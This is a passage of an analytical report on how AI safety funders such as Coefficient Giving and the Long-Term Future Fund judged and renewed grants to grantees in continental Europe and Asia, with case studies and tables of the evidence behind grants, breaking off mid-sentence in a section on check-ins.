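# How AI safety philanthropies have evaluated grantees in Europe and Asia

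## The funders, the grantees and what counts as a review

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. A few philanthropic funders pay for most of the work done outside AI companies and governments. Nearly all of these funders, and most of the organisations they support, have their staff in the United States or Britain. But they have also funded a research group in Prague, a policy institute in Geneva, a community centre in Singapore and many individual researchers across continental Europe and Asia. An evaluator in California presumably meets these grantees less often. Public records partly show how the funders judged them, and whether the funders checked what one grant had achieved before making the next. The records are uneven because funders differ in who makes the decisions and what they publish about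 them.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum. Staff usually find grantees through their own research, less often through applications. In Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this grantmaking put commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected over $1 billion for 2026. The bulletin's 2025 figures cover a slightly different set of 226 grants, totaling about $400 million, or roughly $1.8 million each.

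At Coefficient Giving, one staff member, the grant investigator, looks into a proposal, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one other person. The organisation has also shortened its investigations. It approved $10 million towards a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. Working that fast probably leaves less time to write things down. Another difficulty dates from the start of the programme in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few interventions looked obviously useful then, so the organisation gave grantees wide latitude and funded people who disagreed with one another about the risks. That approach leaves a funder with no single standard for judging grantees afterwards.

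The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, using other people's donations. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity at the centre of the movement to do good by evidence and calculation. By the time it closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the part of the Centre that housed it. The average grant was a little over $40,000. Its managers spent a minority of their working time deciding grants. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives as the reason that people who spend most of their week running organisations or doing safety research have a better feel for such work than full-time grantmakers do.

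The same announcement gives three reasons for the closure. The managers had other work they considered more valuable, other funders had moved into the field, and some of the grants they liked best (to individuals, to companies, to projects close to politics) created legal trouble for the Centre. They chose not to hand the name to a new team because, in the lead manager's view, the track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". If he is right, much of the knowledge about past grantees was in the managers' heads, and a grantee who applies to the successor starts largely from scratch. The Long-Term Future Fund split its remaining money between existing applicants and similar projects (about $2.8 million, with the old managers still deciding) and a seed grant to the successor (about $0.9 million).

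That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, run by Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It has full-time staff and takes applications at any time. Its grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. At launch, EA Funds promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, with sample write-ups of its reasons for grants and some assessment of impact. The old fund used to publish payout reports, which listed grants with reasons, but the bulletin notes that it had not posted one for a long time.

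Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In each round, a panel of evaluators called recommenders scores the applicants, and a procedure called the S-Process converts the scores into grant sizes, which Tallinn can then adjust. The fund's grants grew from $2 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, to nearly $35 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis, reports that the 2025 round covered 89 organisations and that about 86% of the money went to AI. The mean grant was just under $390,000, but the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants from about $16,000 to just over $2 million. For most grantees, it gives the purpose as "general support" and offers no reasons. The fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026.

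The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells past grantees that earlier funding doesn't guarantee more, that they must submit a new application, and that the recommenders change with every round. A group in Prague that wins grants three years in a row may therefore have persuaded three different panels, none of which was required to look at what the previous grant produced. The repeat grants have some value as independent confirmation of the earlier decisions, but very little as reviews of the work those decisions funded.

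Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is more a platform than a fund. Projects post their applications publicly on the site, where donors decide what to support. Some of the money goes through regrantors, who receive a budget from a funder and spend it on their own judgement. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Manifund's 2025 total at $6 million across 234 grants, an average of around $26,000. Manifund granted about $3 million more in the first half of 2026. A decision can take only days.

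These funders overlap. In 2026 Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, started Lightcone Commons, a platform that runs the S-Process for any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. Tallinn and Moskovitz both joined its first round, and it had decided that round's grants by November. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money goes through the platform, which also takes in applications from Manifund. So a European group with support from three funders may have convinced fewer than three sets of people. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are both heavily exposed to AI valuations. If so, they may rise and fall together, and after a crash a grant might go unrenewed for reasons unrelated to the grantee.

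This report includes smaller funders where they have left a record. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, is unusual in being based in continental Europe. It gave an estimated $30 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the bulletin. In autumn 2026 it joined Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth around $10 million on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI.

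### Which grantees count

The main hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, and London with Oxford and Cambridge. In this report, a grantee outside the hubs is a person or organisation that worked mainly in continental Europe or Asia when the funder made the grant. This depends on where the work happens, whatever its subject. For example, the Oxford China Policy Lab, to which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $719,000 in 2025, is excluded because it studies China from a hub.

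The payee's address is a poor guide to where a grantee is based. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can support an individual only through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money on a project's behalf, and many sponsors are American. AI Safety Camp, an online programme whose participants join from many countries, received its 2025 grant through a US sponsor called Ashgro. In this report, an online programme's region is where its organisers live and work, because funders evaluate the organisers. AI Safety Camp therefore counts as European.

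This report includes grantees who moved to a hub after receiving their grant. Researchers whose projects go well are the most likely to get job offers from Berkeley or London, so excluding those who moved would make European grants look worse than they were. A grant that paid for the move also counts if the recipient was living in Europe or Asia when the funder approved it. The report excludes grants to people who grew up in, for example, Poland but applied from California.

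This report uses groups in Britain only for contrast, including those outside London, Oxford and Cambridge. They work in English, under one legal system, and are a train ride from several funders' staff. Mixing them with groups in Prague or Singapore would hide the distance that makes the comparison interesting.

Clear cases of European and Asian grantees on the 2025 list include the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group in Prague ($706,000), the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva ($400,000), the Singapore AI Safety Hub ($336,000), SaferAI in Paris ($311,000), AI Safety Camp ($200,000) and ALTER, a research association in Israel, which is geographically in Asia ($82,000). These six, which are not all such grantees in the round, total $2.035 million. That is about 6% of what the fund recommended, and the same amount as its largest single recommendation, to the AI Futures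 Project.

Some groups have no grant because of where they are based, whatever the quality of their work. Lightcone Commons accepts applicants from anywhere, but its *Apply for funding* page warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund excludes charities in countries adversarial to the United States, and by default recommends funding companies only if they are in the US, Britain, Canada or Australia. A strong Indian group without a grant from either funder may never have had a chance of getting one.

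### Four moments of judgement

If a small research group in Warsaw asks for $60,000 to cover a year's work, the funder can judge the request by the proposal, perhaps some earlier papers, and the word of people who know the applicants. Five months into the grant, someone from the funder may call to ask how things are going. This is a check-in, an informal conversation that seldom leaves a public record. Open Philanthropy published a policy on check-ins in 2018. If the group asks for another $90,000 in the eleventh month, the funder can compare what it paid for with what it got. Three years later, an outsider may review the fund's old grants to judge whether the group's work mattered, which is called a retrospective.

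People tend to use "evaluate" for four different judgements a funder makes about a grantee: the initial funding decision, check-ins during the grant, retrospectives, and the decision on a further grant. The initial decision is a forecast. A check-in can rescue a project that has gone wrong, but a friendly call is weak evidence of results. A retrospective can assess long-term results, but it comes too late to stop a second payment. The decision on a further grant is the only one made when the funder both knows the results and still controls the money, so the record of that decision deserves the closest reading.

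A documented review is a written assessment of what an earlier grant achieved, made before the funder decided on the next one. It can be short. A paragraph within the published reasons for the new grant is enough if it weighs what the earlier money produced: the Warsaw group promised two papers, finished one, and the one was good. Praise for the people does not qualify, and neither does a description of their plans. A repeat grant, meaning any later grant from the same funder to the same grantee, then falls into one of three grades:

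- Review published: anyone can read the assessment.
- Review reported: the funder states that it assessed the earlier grant but has not published the assessment.
- No review on record: the funder has published neither an assessment nor a statement that it made one.

A statement such as "We looked at what they did last year and were satisfied" gets the middle grade. "We remain excited about this team" does not, because someone could write it without having looked at anything.

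Coefficient Giving's announcement of its $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is an example of how the grades apply. The announcement names the two grantmakers behind the renewal, says the sum is more than double the previous four years of support, and describes how Epoch AI plans to grow. It also praises the organisation as a public source of truth on AI. On that announcement alone, the renewal gets the lowest grade, no review on record. The grantmakers probably wrote a long internal assessment, but the grade reflects only what a funder disclosed, so a careful but private funder gets the same grade as a careless one.

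### Hits-based giving

Most of these funders would object to having their grants judged one at a time, because they practise some version of hits-based giving. They fund many long shots and expect a few large successes to justify the whole portfolio. EA Funds tells donors to the Transformative AI Fund that most grants will achieve little or nothing and that an occasional large success will make up for the rest.

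Suppose a fund makes twenty grants of $50,000, totalling $1 million. Fifteen achieve nothing. Four produce work worth roughly what it cost, or $200,000 in total. The last grantee starts an organisation whose value to the field, if anyone could measure it, would be $3 million. An auditor who assessed each grant separately would report that three quarters had failed, even though the portfolio returned $3.2 million on $1 million.

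A fund with good judgement can also have a long run of misses by chance. If each grant has a 1 in 20 chance of being a hit, a fund that makes twenty grants will have no hits about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A fund half as good, with a 1 in 40 chance per grant, will have none about 60% of the time. Twenty straight misses are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely from the worse fund. If a region received just six of the grants, the chance of no hits there is 74%, even if its applicants are as promising as everyone else. A handful of disappointing European grants is therefore very weak evidence about Europe, or about the people who chose the grants.

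A funder should still review grantees before renewing their grants. Suppose all twenty grantees apply for another $50,000, and the $3 million success depends on its founder getting that second grant. Renewing everyone costs $1 million. A review that identifies ten of the fifteen failures saves $500,000. But the future success may look unimpressive after a year, and a reviewer who wants to see finished papers might reject it too. If the chance of that mistake is above about one in six, the review loses more than it saves on average, even before counting the time it takes. A review's usefulness therefore depends on whether the evaluator can distinguish a project that is starting slowly from one that will fail. For a grantee in Warsaw or Singapore, that depends on what evidence reaches the evaluator.

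## What the Long-Term Future Fund's written reasons for European grants relied on

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports are the fullest public record of the evidence an evaluator received. In them, the fund's managers explained individual grants under their own names. The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote its explanation, and the reports give no information about the applicants the fund turned down. But the managers were often blunt about what they did not know. Oliver Habryka, who wrote most of the long explanations, noted in the *April 2019* report that more publicly defensible arguments existed for some of his grants, but that he had tried to write down the reasoning that actually moved him, even where it was hard to follow.

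The fund paid $875,150 to 21 recipients in that round. It gave very different amounts of explanation for two of these grants, one to a community centre in Moscow and the other to a group in Zürich.

### Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow

Kocherga was an "anti-café", where visitors paid for their time and not for drinks. It hosted events for people interested in effective altruism and rationality. The rationality movement is centred on the website LessWrong. Its members try to reason more carefully, and many early AI safety researchers came from it. Vyacheslav Matyuhin applied on the team's behalf for money to hire two more people, improve the centre's workshops, build a website where members could arrange their own meetings, and cover running costs until Kocherga made a profit. The case for the $50,000 was that a stronger community in Moscow would eventually contribute people and ideas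 to AI safety, though none of the planned work was AI safety research.

Habryka relied almost entirely on public evidence and mentioned no referee or visit. Russian rationalists had translated two long works popular in the movement, the essay collection *The Sequences* and the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and had used Kickstarter to distribute more than 7,000 printed copies of the novel. Kocherga's events drew about 100 attendees a week. He concluded from the organisers' own write-up on LessWrong that they were good at running a space, that attendance and funding had grown steadily, that the centre had largely covered its own costs for four years, and that its members cared about careful thinking.

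The attendance figure does not show whether any attendees went on to useful work. The translations and the Kickstarter campaign were achievements of the Russian community as a whole, and Habryka did not explain how much Matyuhin's team contributed. Habryka also called the café financially self-sustaining, while Matyuhin was asking for help with current expenses. Both can be true if the expenses came from the expansion, but Habryka did not address this.

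Language was the harder problem. Habryka was "not aware of any major insights or unusually talented people from this community", and he expected the language barrier to be a big part of the reason. He could not easily tell whether the community was producing good work in Russian or no good work at all. Instead of settling that, he asked a question he felt better able to judge, which was whether the grant would help talent and ideas flow from Russia to the English-speaking world, where he expected the vast majority of intellectual progress to happen. By that standard, a regular who moves to Berkeley counts for much more than one who stays in Moscow and writes well in Russian. He saw some value in people who could take up policy work open only to Russian speakers, but he found such work hard to evaluate.

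Habryka also worried that closer ties with effective altruism would weaken the group's focus on good reasoning, as he thought had happened to some local and student groups. The EA Meta Fund, a sister fund that he considered a slightly better fit, had already declined the application. He recommended the grant anyway, but would want to talk more with the organisers and learn more about the structure and culture of the Russian groups before making more grants like it.

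In the fund's *August 2019* report, he added that he saw Kocherga as the only promising project of its kind in Russia. When a category he thought important had few available projects, he often funded one that cleared a moderate bar for quality. The grant therefore doesn't mean that he had found Matyuhin's team better than similar teams elsewhere. The fund's reports up to July 2021 list no second grant to Kocherga and don't describe what the first one achieved. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher whose own $41,337 grant appears in the fund's *November 2020* report, later rated the Kocherga grant in a retrospective.

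### Two sentences for Zürich

Alex Lintz and collaborators from the effective altruism group in Zürich asked for $17,900 to run a two-day workshop on careers in AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should control AI. Helen Toner, then one of the fund's managers, explained the grant in two sentences. The first described the workshop and its goals. In the second, she agreed with the organisers that the field was immature and hard to enter, and called their plan a promising way to help participants orient themselves.

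Toner's explanation is about 70 words long, against roughly 600 for Kocherga. She cited no evidence about the organisers, such as an earlier event, a referee or a personal impression, though she may well have had some. The managers warned in the same report that the length of an explanation depended on how much time its author had, so a short one doesn't prove that the decision was careless. They also wrote short explanations for grants to non-Europeans. Matt Wage, another manager, was just as brief as Toner about $40,000 for Shahar Avin, a researcher in Cambridge, but he did mention a report Avin had written and recommendations from several people the fund trusted.

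Neither explanation includes a numerical target. But whoever judges the next application could check Habryka's doubts about Kocherga a year later by asking whether any unusually talented people had emerged or whether the culture had changed. Toner's two sentences about the workshop contain no prediction that could have turned out wrong.

### Six kinds of evidence

In the reports from November 2018 to December 2021, managers cited six main kinds of evidence for grants with a European connection: personal acquaintance, references from people they trusted, the applicant's public writing, attendance or output figures, feedback from participants, and their own reading of the applicant's work.

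The fund relied on references for the largest of these grants. Vojtěch Kovařík, who had done research in mathematics and game theory, received $43,000 to spend a year moving into AI safety. Habryka's main reason, given in *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups*, was that a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, had told the fund that Kovařík seemed to have performed well as an intern there. The largest grant in this group also relied on references, in a looser sense. It gave $305,000 through EA Switzerland to PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that pairs people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, attributed that decision primarily to the strong selection of mentors who were excited to take part. Mentors' enthusiasm is decent evidence that a programme is well designed, but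 weaker evidence that the fellows will stay in the field afterwards. The managers worried most that fellows would not stay, and saw the grant partly as a way to find out.

The fund relied on acquaintance alone for one very small grant, $1,571 for Fabio Haenel to attend a two-week summer school on science diplomacy in Barcelona. The head of EA Funds had met Haenel and had a positive impression of him, and because the amount was so small, Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, deferred to Haenel's own view of the course (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). This seems sensible, since a few hours of investigation could easily have cost more than it saved.

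Some managers also read applicants' work. Adam Gleave, a fund manager and doctoral student in AI safety, wrote the case for Adam Shimi in the fund's *May 2021* report. Shimi had a recent doctorate from IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, and wanted $60,000 for a year of independent research. Gleave had read Shimi's literature review on what it means for a system to pursue goals, and explained why he found its classification useful. He also noted that Shimi's earlier papers on distributed computing had only six citations, and said he didn't know that area well enough to judge them himself. Explanations based on an applicant's work, like Gleave's comments on the review, are the most informative in the reports because readers can check them against the work itself.

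The fund's managers rarely cited feedback from participants. In the November 2018 report, they based their support for the second year of Jan Kulveit's summer school on AI safety partly on "private knowledge some of us have about participants and their experiences". A manager surveyed past participants of only one European grantee, AI Safety Camp, which the fund first supported with a grant for a camp near Madrid.

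The table has one row per grant and leaves out the camp. Where managers did not specify a grantee's location, the grantee was probably in Europe. Some of these grants were for forecasting or biological risk, which the fund judged by the same methods.

| Report | Grantee and purpose | Amount | Location | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Kulveit, AI safety summer school | $21,000 | Not specified | Participant feedback (private); public materials |
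| April 2019 | Matyuhin, Kocherga | $50,000 | Moscow | Public writing; attendance and output figures |
| April 2019 | Lintz, AI governance workshop | $17,900 | Zürich | None beyond the plan |
| April 2019 | Yagudin, books for mathematics olympiads | $28,000 (a private donor paid) | Russia | None on the applicant; record of partner groups |
| November 2019 | Kovařík, move into AI safety | $43,000 | Not specified | Reference |
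| November 2020 | Bernard, accuracy of long-range forecasts | Up to $55,000 | Paris | References; public talk and paper; manager's reading |
| November 2020 | Sharkey, monitoring AI agents | $44,668 | Not specified; earlier in Zürich | Manager's reading; researchers' opinions of the proposal |
| May 2021 | Shimi, independent research | $60,000 | Not specified; doctorate in Toulouse | Public writing; manager's reading; citation count |
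| May 2021 | Nederlof, student research programme | $34,064 | Geneva | Group's past events and alumni, without figures |
| July 2021 | EA Switzerland, stipends for four students | $11,094 | Switzerland | Other programmes' referral of the students |
| July 2021 | Haenel, summer school | $1,571 | Not specified; course in Barcelona | Acquaintance |
| December 2021 | PIBBSS fellowship | $305,000 | Swiss payee | Mentors' willingness to take part |
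| December 2021 | Zilgalvis, biology degree in California | $250,000 | Belgium | Reference; conversation |
| December 2021 | Shimi, additional funds | $17,355 | Not specified | Manager's general view of his research |

Six of the fourteen grants relied on references in some form, if mentors' interest and the referral of students count as references. Those six account for about three quarters of the $939,000, though most of that went to PIBBSS and Zilgalvis. Only two explanations include figures about what the applicant had done. In three cases (the Zürich workshop, the olympiad books and the Swiss stipends), the managers cited none of the six kinds of evidence about the people who would run the project. Bergal wrote that the Swiss programme was so new that she was unsure of its quality.

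### How the explanations shrank

The long explanations of 2019 took a lot of time to write, and the managers soon ran short of it. In November 2019 Habryka published brief reasons for 15 grants and planned to publish detailed ones within a few weeks. The round's total is $471,000 in the forum version and $466,000 in the version on the fund's own site, Habryka (2019). Habryka had still not published the longer reasons by the time of the fund's *April 2020* report. The pandemic had disrupted his plans, he was cutting back his time on the fund, and he now put the chance of longer write-ups for either round at around 40%.

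Some people told the fund that a frank public assessment might put them off applying. In November 2020 the fund made its first anonymous grant, up to $40,000 for a doctoral student, and asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher outside the fund, to check the decision. He thought the grant was clearly good enough. In July 2021 the fund's managers announced that public reports were now optional for everyone.

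For December 2021, Bergal and colleagues reported 34 grantees and about $2.1 million in grants. Two of the 34 had asked the fund to leave them out of the published list, and at least six of those listed were anonymous or used a pseudonym. Several named grantees were listed with a line about their purpose but no reasons for the grant. Bergal explained that the fund was making more grants with limited time, and expected to write one-sentence summaries for most grants in future. Applications then rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, opted out of public reports.

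A later grant for work in Russian illustrates the change. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, lists about $13,000 to Maksim Vymenets in January 2022 for six months of translating AI safety texts into Russian. The entry gives only a name, month, amount and purpose, so a reader can't tell where Vymenets lived, who vouched for him, or whether anyone at the fund could judge a Russian translation. Habryka had openly addressed at least the last of these problems for Kocherga.

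Nobody outside the fund can work out how many of the 52 missing grantees were in Europe, what evidence supported their grants, or how many were receiving a second grant. The missing grants averaged about $27,000, which is typical of grants to individuals, and individuals make up much of the European list. These grants are probably not a random sample, because people early in their careers may not want a small grant to link them publicly to effective altruism. A grantee in Russia after the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine would have had stronger reasons to keep foreign funding private. Any count of the fund's European grants from 2022 on is therefore a minimum.

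### Personal networks and distant applicants

A researcher in Toulouse or Moscow has fewer chances to meet a fund manager, or anyone a manager trusts. If grants depend on such contacts, distant applicants lose money even when their work is equally good. Habryka came close to defending this reliance on contacts in April 2019, when he recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had been in the network for several years. He argued that moving a proven and trusted person into a new role takes less effort than finding a newcomer, and that a similarly skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and show that they could be trusted.

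Several of the Europeans who did get money already had a supporter in Oxford or Berkeley. Kovařík had his internship in Oxford. David Bernard, a doctoral student at the Paris School of Economics, had good references from the Global Priorities Institute, also in Oxford, and Habryka called them important for his assessment. Shimi was working with Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who spent about an hour a week mentoring him. Hubinger was also a guest manager at the fund, and stayed out of the discussion and vote on Shimi's $60,000 grant. But in December 2021, Hubinger evaluated an additional $17,355 grant to Shimi. The short entry doesn't mention their connection, though the mentoring may have ended by then.

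The Long-Term Future Fund gave Stag Lynn $23,000 to improve his technical skills. He had won a gold medal in the Latvian mathematics olympiad and had helped try to start an effective altruism group in Latvia. At the time of the grant, he was living with Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended him, and helping him with odd jobs. Zhu disclosed this in August 2019 and added a second manager's opinion of Lynn.

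When it closed, the fund defended its general approach by saying that practitioners have a better feel for the work. This is a good argument for having someone like Gleave read a literature review, but a weaker answer to the problem of distance, because practitioners get much of that feel from the people and papers around them. Habryka, for example, had more practical experience of rationality groups than most grantmakers could have had, but he still couldn't tell whether Kocherga, the Moscow group, had produced anything good.

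A better defence of relying on the fund's network is that evaluating applicants takes time. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager, estimated in May 2021 that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate well enough. That is enough time to interview the applicant and call a few people who know them, but not to find out what a Russian-speaking community has written over four years. Gleave added in the same report that strong doctoral students can usually get money elsewhere, so a disproportionate number of those who apply to a small fund have been rejected by others. A reference from someone who has worked with the applicant helps to separate the two groups, and a manager without such a contact has good reason to be more cautious. These arguments explain why a sensible fund would rely on its network, but they don't reduce the disadvantage for distant applicants.

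The managers relied on acquaintance at least as heavily when they recommended grants to people in their own circles. In April 2019 Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house as him. He wrote that he had seen no concrete, externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence, and relied on his own impressions and a strong recommendation from Flexman's collaborator. Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan, with whom he had founded a company, because he found the research promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. In August 2019 Zhu recommended $10,000 for the note-taking company Roam Research, whose chief executive was his friend and former housemate.

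The fund did not hold Europeans to a separate standard. Habryka wanted to know more before funding another project like Kocherga, but he also wrote that he would want to spend much more time reading McCaslin's work if she asked for another grant. However, knowing a manager personally could substitute for a public record, and only applicants near the managers had that option. Flexman received $20,000 without verifiable evidence. Kocherga's application had the support of four years of operation and a weekly attendance figure, and nothing suggests that a manager would have funded it on a good feeling about Matyuhin alone.

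A lack of connections evidently did not rule out funding for a cheap or low-risk project. Mikhail Yagudin wanted $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to participants in two mathematics olympiads, in Kyiv and Saint Petersburg. Habryka did not know him, had received no strong endorsement of his team, and considered the team the weakest part of the argument for the grant. He recommended it anyway, because Yagudin was working with two groups that had run similar projects successfully and because he saw little risk of harm. A private donor paid before the fund's parent charity had decided. In May 2021, after a conversation, Hubinger supported a $2,491 grant to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who was "pretty unknown to all of us", on the strength of the research idea. Hubinger did not specify where Carauleanu was based.

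Distance could even help an organiser, as it did for Kocherga, which benefited from being the only project of its kind in Russia. An independent researcher in Europe gets no such advantage, because a paper written in Toulouse competes with papers from everywhere else. The objection about networks is therefore stronger for individual researchers than for people building local groups.

After some donors asked how the fund handled conflicts of interest, EA Funds began developing a policy and planned stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances, according to the fund's *September 2020* report. That report and later ones include notes about managers who stayed out of a decision. Such rules limit favouritism towards friends, but they don't help an applicant in Warsaw whom no manager has heard of, because the managers lack evidence about that applicant.

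Networks also influenced what managers counted as success. Gooen supported Naomi Nederlof's programme in Geneva, writing that the local group had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to work on the long-term future. He added that they typically leave, largely because the organisations that do such work are elsewhere. Bergal supported paying Kristaps Zilgalvis, who was living in Belgium, to study in San Diego, partly because she guessed that attending a good American or British university increases a person's impact, more so if it is close to a key hub. These judgements may be right, but people who move to a hub also become easier for managers to notice, so a European group whose best members stay at home will tend to look less productive than it is.

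The published grants can't show how large the disadvantage was. Suppose 20 applicants have a contact whom a manager trusts, 100 equally good applicants have none, and the fund approves ten from each group. Its reports would look even-handed, with half the grants going to people without connections, even though connected applicants had a 50% chance of a grant and the others 10%. Detecting this would require the rejected applications, sorted by region and by who vouched for whom. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 54% of applications in late 2021, not counting those it rejected at first glance, but did not break the figure down by region.

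## What Coefficient Giving publishes on its European grants and how it renews them

Coefficient Giving makes much larger grants than the Long-Term Future Fund did and explains them in far fewer words. In 2024, then called Open Philanthropy, it gave $130,000 to ETH Zürich, a Swiss technical university, to test whether AI agents can design attacks that get past defences described in research papers. Open Philanthropy's *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* is four sentences long and gives the amount, the purpose, the professor in charge (Florian Tramèr), the call for proposals behind the grant, and the focus area. Good Ventures, one of the foundations that pay out these grants, posted the same sentences under the same title and dated the award to September. Neither page states why the funder chose this proposal over others, whom it consulted, what concerns it had, or what result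 it hoped for.

Open Philanthropy published two sentences on its $575,000 grant to the University of Tübingen in Germany, which was for Matthias Bethge to study how AI systems can withstand inputs designed to fool them. Its description of a $25,000 grant for Tramèr and a doctoral student, Javier Rando, is equally short. That grant was for a competition at a 2024 conference on detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. It was probably the earlier of Tramèr's two grants, but the text on the benchmark grant doesn't mention it. The competition money also went to a different official recipient, the ETH Zurich Foundation (USA), so anyone matching grants by recipient could easily miss that both supported the same professor.

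The gap matters less for professors, because anyone can read their papers and judge their work. A summer camp has no comparable public record, so the funder's explanation may be the only evidence an outsider has.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff usually drafted these explanations, the investigator who judged the grant approved them, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. In 2023 the funder stopped naming most individual recipients and removed names from some older pages, so an outsider often can't tell how many grants a researcher in Berlin has had. Since mid-2025 it has published database entries instead of pages, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* still tells grantees to expect a broad public outline of the grant's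 purpose and rationale. In the ETH Zürich case, the published rationale consisted only of the names of a call for proposals and a focus area.

### An early page with reasons and doubts

The funder used to publish much more about its grants. In 2016 it gave $1,035,000 over two years to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation whose workshops teach people to recognise their biases and make better decisions. The grant included $120,000 for EuroSPARC, a pilot of an eight-day summer programme in Europe for mathematically gifted high school students. Open Philanthropy explained that CFAR shared its values, was short of money, and had already drawn some talented people into work on AI risk.

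The funder also published its reservations about the grant. It considered CFAR's management and operations below the standard it normally expects, and had seen only limited improvement in two years. Part of the case for CFAR was that one of its programmes had recruited researchers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The funder reported that, after deciding on the grant, it finished its own evaluation of that institute and substantially lowered its estimate of how valuable such recruits were.

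For EuroSPARC, the page gives a budget (10 instructors, roughly 20 students, no fees) and the funder's judgement that the pilot would probably not happen that year without the grant. The funder planned to ask afterwards whether the programme had attracted a good group of students, whether they had enjoyed it, and whether instructors from SPARC, the American programme it copied, thought it had gone well. These are weak tests, because students at a free camp tend to enjoy it and the instructors were hardly neutral. Still, because the page lists the questions, a reader could look for the answers a year later. The conditions for renewing the whole grant were firmer, and included published figures on how many CFAR alumni had changed their career plans, but none of them concerned the European pilot.

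Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* gives similarly frank reasons for a $304,000 grant to the American programme in May 2016. The funder found SPARC's impact hard to assess because the programme was only three years old and its participants were still at school. It relied largely on its good opinion of several instructors. Personal impressions influenced this grant, as they did decisions at the Long-Term Future Fund, and in this case they favoured people in California.

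That September, the funder stopped writing in detail about every grant. Until then, in-depth write-ups had been the norm, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant*.

### The European Summer Program on Rationality

The pilot grew into the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), which the funder supported three more times.

| Year | Amount | Purpose | Grounds given | Earlier support mentioned |
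|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $120,000, within the CFAR grant | Eight-day pilot for about 20 students | CFAR's record of attracting talent; pilot unlikely without the money | A grant to SPARC |
| 2017 | $340,000 over two years | Two-week camp for about 40 students aged 16–19 | Expected to direct participants towards important problems | SPARC only |
| 2019 | $510,000 over two years | General support | Fits the focus area | The 2017 grant |
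| 2022 | $4,715,000 | General support, including an alumni residency in London | Fits the focus area | None |

In 2017 Open Philanthropy was "excited" about the camp because it expected the camp to orient participants to problems it considered high-impact, which might lead them to do more good. Information about the 20 students who had attended the year before would have been natural evidence for this forecast, but the page doesn't mention the pilot or answer any of the three questions about it.

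The 2019 page contains no forecast. Open Philanthropy named the investigator, Claire Zabel, and noted that the grant followed its May 2017 support and that ESPR had recently become independent of CFAR. Independence may have been a point in the programme's favour, given the funder's doubts about CFAR's management, but readers would need to know the 2016 page to see that.

The 2022 grant was more than nine times the size of the one before and makes up 83% of the programme's total from the four grants. For comparison, the funder gave SPARC $700,000 over two years in 2022. Open Philanthropy explained the European grant in two short paragraphs, with no duration, number of students, result or reference to an earlier grant. The programme had evidently grown, since the text refers to several summer programmes and an upper age limit of 20. The grant also paid for the residency in London, but the page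 doesn't give the amount. If this was a large share, much of the biggest grant to a European youth programme was spent on bringing its graduates to a main hub.

The funder may have had good evidence for such an increase. Students from the 2016 pilot would have been in their early or mid-twenties by 2022, so staff could have seen what some of them had chosen to do. The funder had also surveyed people in the field in 2020 about what had shaped their careers. But it published no assessment of the earlier grants with any of the three repeat grants, and no statement that it had made one.

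### Check-ins and the shorter renewal

The funder did have a procedure for reviewing earlier grants, at least from 2018. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, set it out. About every six months, a staff member would have an informal phone call with the grantee about what was working, what had gone wrong and what came next. The staff member would then report internally under three headings:

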